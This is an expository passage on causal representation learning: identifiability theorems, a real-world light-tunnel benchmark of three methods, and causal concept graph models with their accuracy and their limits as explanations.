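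Schölkopf and colleagues point out that infinitely many such solutions exist when all the data come from a single distribution. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) therefore call the problem provably hard in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, citing Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019).

Interventions can help us choose between the two descriptions. If someone turns up the lamp so that average brightness rises by 1, the average angle stays the same, but U and V both rise by about 0.7. The intervention therefore changes one variable if we use brightness and angle, but two if we use U and V. If we assume that the person changed only one thing, brightness and angle are the better description.

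### What the theorems guarantee

Researchers have turned this idea into a series of *identifiability* theorems, which give conditions under which the data determine the hidden variables. As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains, the goal is usually to recover each true variable Z* up to its position in the list and the scale on which we measure it:

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

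Here π reorders the variables and each ψ is an invertible function of a single variable. A network that meets this standard might return the camera angle first and brightness second, with brightness reversed to run from light to dark. That would be good enough for a causal model, but someone would still have to inspect the results to work out which variable is which, because the theorems don't provide labels.

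A weaker guarantee applies only to blocks of variables. We might learn that three numbers together describe the lamp, without being able to separate its brightness from its colour.

How much we can recover depends on the type of intervention. A *hard* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, like a law that fixes whether people smoke. A *soft* intervention changes the mechanism but keeps the causes, like the helpline. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports a 2023 result that, for linear models, one hard intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to identify the causal model. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), with soft interventions we may recover each variable only mixed with its parents. We may also learn which variables are upstream of which, but not which causes are direct.

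To see where the mixture comes from, suppose that wetness is W = aR + N, where R is rainfall and N is everything else that affects wetness. A network might learn W′ = W + R instead. Since

$$W' = (a+1)R + N$$

the wrong variable has a mechanism of the same form. If a soft intervention changes a, it changes one mechanism in either description, so we can't tell which is right. If a hard intervention covers the ground and cuts the link with rain, W no longer depends on rainfall but W′ still does, and this exposes the mistake.

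The difference matters for interpretability because a householder understands "wetness" but has no word for a mixture of wetness and rainfall. If a learned variable is such a mixture, then in Tull and colleagues' terms, neither it nor any box that has it as an input or output has an interpretation.

Recent theorems require less from the experimenter. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that data from sufficiently varied environments can reveal the whole hidden graph, even if the form of the relation between the variables and the measurements is unknown. Some of the recovered variables may still be mixed with some of their parents.

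*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) requires at least as many environments as hidden variables. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, it is enough for the number of environments to grow with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, even if nobody knows which variables each environment altered.

Intuitively, so few environments could suffice because a single environment can alter many variables at once. Ten environments allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of "altered" and "not altered", so each of 1,000 variables could have its own pattern. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that one intervention per variable may be necessary, because the two theorems make different assumptions about the interventions.

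All of these results assume limits on what may vary. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) concludes that changes between environments can identify hidden variables only if the model limits which aspects of the mechanisms and measurements may change. The theorems don't show whether those limits hold for a hospital with data from five cities. Many of them also assume infinite data, and don't guarantee that a particular training run will find the right answer.

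### A test with real light

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on a simple physical system, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five settings determine what the camera records: the red, green and blue levels of the lamp and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose the settings, so they knew which variables the methods should find. An ordinary network trained with the correct settings as labels could read all five from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

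The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, compares images from before and after interventions on single variables. Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 images, and also artificial images from a simulator that imitates the tunnel without random noise.

| | Perfect score | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true variables | 1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
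| Errors in the graph | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Five variables form only ten pairs, so a graph with 7.6 errors is mostly wrong. The method also returned very different graphs when the researchers repeated the training from new starting points. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to measurement noise, which every real camera has.

The second method looks for what different kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the lamp's colours but failed to recover the filter angles from the images. The failure is odd because the other measurement in that comparison was an almost perfect reading of the angle.

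The third, CITRIS, learns from sequences labelled with the variable the experimenter altered at each step. Ideally, each learned variable would predict its own true variable with a score of 1 and the others with a score of 0. The average score for the right variable was 0.09, while the highest score for a wrong one was 0.62. CITRIS did about as badly on the simulated images.

The results don't refute the theorems. Gamella and colleagues followed the methods' assumptions about how the variables affect each other and about the interventions, so only the way the tunnel produces images could violate the methods' assumptions. They attribute the contrastive method's failure to such a violation, but they couldn't rule out that the other two methods failed because of too little data or an unsuitable network design. They also left out a step that the developers of CITRIS had used to select the best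 model, because it requires knowing the true variables.

Still, these are bad results on a system with five variables and simple physics. Gamella and colleagues argue that theory is no longer the only bottleneck, and that researchers should put equal effort into making methods work reliably. They say researchers in the field acknowledge a lack of real-world applications. Researchers had mostly tested new methods on artificial data generated to fit each method's assumptions.

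*CausalVerse* (2025) attempts a better compromise by providing realistic simulated images and videos whose true causal variables are known, so researchers can test different methods on the same scenes. A simulation can be much more complicated than the light tunnel, but it may lack the kind of camera noise that made the contrastive method fail.

### A network with a graph of concepts

We can train a network with labels for the variables we want, rather than relying on it to discover meaningful ones. A *concept bottleneck model* is trained this way. It first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "red" and "round", and then uses only those to predict the final label, such as "tomato". Each concept directly affects the final label but no other concept.

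Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, let the concepts affect each other as well. For each image, their model works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image into two lists of numbers for each concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent.
2. A classifier uses these lists to estimate the probability p that the concept is present, and the model blends them into p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.
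3. A second predictor estimates each concept again from the blended lists of the other concepts. A matrix A of learned weights controls how much each contributes, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow.

The final label is one of the variables in this graph. During training, step 3 uses the true labels of the other concepts instead of the estimates. After training, the model uses the image to predict the concepts that have no parents, then follows the arrows from parents to children.

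The model learns the graph together with everything else. Its initial weights depend on how well each label predicts the others in the training data. Training removes weak arrows and adds a penalty for loops:

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Big(I + \frac{\beta}{k}\, A \circ A\Big)^{k}\right) - k$$

Here k is the number of variables, β is a constant, I is the identity matrix, A ∘ A squares each weight, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. With two concepts (k = 2), β = 1, and weights a and b for the arrows in the two directions, the penalty is a²b²/2, which is zero only if at least one of the weights is zero. The penalty doesn't favour either direction, so the learned graph can be free of loops but have arrows that point the wrong way.

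Users can correct a concept that the model has missed in an image, which also improves its estimates of variables further along the causal arrows. Dominici and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, which they had altered to make the model less accurate. After seven corrections, accuracy on the remaining variables had risen by about 15 percentage points. A concept bottleneck model needed corrections to all its concepts for a similar gain, because correcting one doesn't affect the others.

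Users can also block one concept's influence on another with a do-intervention. In the experiments, blocking reduced this influence to exactly zero, whereas about 98% or more remained in a concept bottleneck. But Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

### Accuracy

Dominici and colleagues compared the models on four datasets. Checkmark is a small artificial table, dSprites contains pictures of simple shapes, CelebA contains the celebrity photographs, and CIFAR10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. The figures are the percentages of all concept and final-label predictions that were correct.

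| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 94.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.3 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| Concept graph from a discovery algorithm | 89.4 | 99.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Concept graph learned in training | 88.2 | 99.4 | 78.2 | 93.3 |

They describe their model as matching the black box. This slightly overstates the result, because the version that learns its own graph is 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points behind on three of the four datasets. On Checkmark, the results varied so much between training runs that the gap may not mean much, but on CelebA and CIFAR10 the gap is clearly larger than the variation. The model still beats the concept bottleneck on CIFAR10. The discovery algorithm was too slow for that dataset, which has many more concepts.

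So the loss in accuracy is small, in line with Rudin's view that readable models often lose little. But results on four standard datasets don't show how much accuracy such models would lose in a hospital or a bank.

### Does the graph describe the model or the world?

The researchers know the true causal structure in dSprites because they built it into the data. A heart on the right of the picture is large, and a heart at the top is red. The discovery algorithm recovered these rules, but the version that learned its graph during training instead produced a graph in which size determines shape and shape determines colour.

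This version got 99.4% of its predictions right, the same as the version with the correct graph. Large objects are more often hearts, so size helps predict shape whichever way the arrow points. But setting the size to "large" in this model changes its estimate of the shape, although enlarging a square doesn't turn it into a heart.

CelebA has no known true graph, but some of the learned rules are clearly not causal. One predicts that a person is male if there is no lipstick and no heavy make-up. This rule may predict well for celebrity photographs, but removing lipstick doesn't change a person's sex. The two versions of the model also have opposite arrows between "attractive" and "wearing lipstick". The arrow runs from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick" in the graph learned in training, and the other way in the other version.

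Dominici and colleagues say their graph describes how the model makes decisions, not how the world works. They note that retraining the model on the same data can produce a different graph. They don't consider this a defect, because a model can reach the same prediction in several ways and there is no single true graph. Users can inspect several trained models and choose the fairest. They also argue that a model shouldn't always match the world. For example, if past decisions were biased, we may want a model that leaves out the bias.

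*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model *causally transparent* if users can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and *causally reliable* if that structure matches the world. Dominici and colleagues aim only for transparency, and say that getting both usually requires combining their kind of model with causal discovery. Their explanations therefore describe the model, and someone who wants advice on how to act in the world would need separate evidence that the causal arrows are correct.

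The graph is incomplete even as a description of the model. The readable rules leave out the lists of numbers that the encoder produces, and Dominici and colleagues note that these numbers can change the prediction for a particular image. This omission also limits what an auditor can prove. If no path leads from "male" to the final label, changing that concept will never change the label. But the lists for the other concepts come from the whole photograph, so they could still carry information about the person's sex to the final label under names such as "smiling" or "wavy hair".
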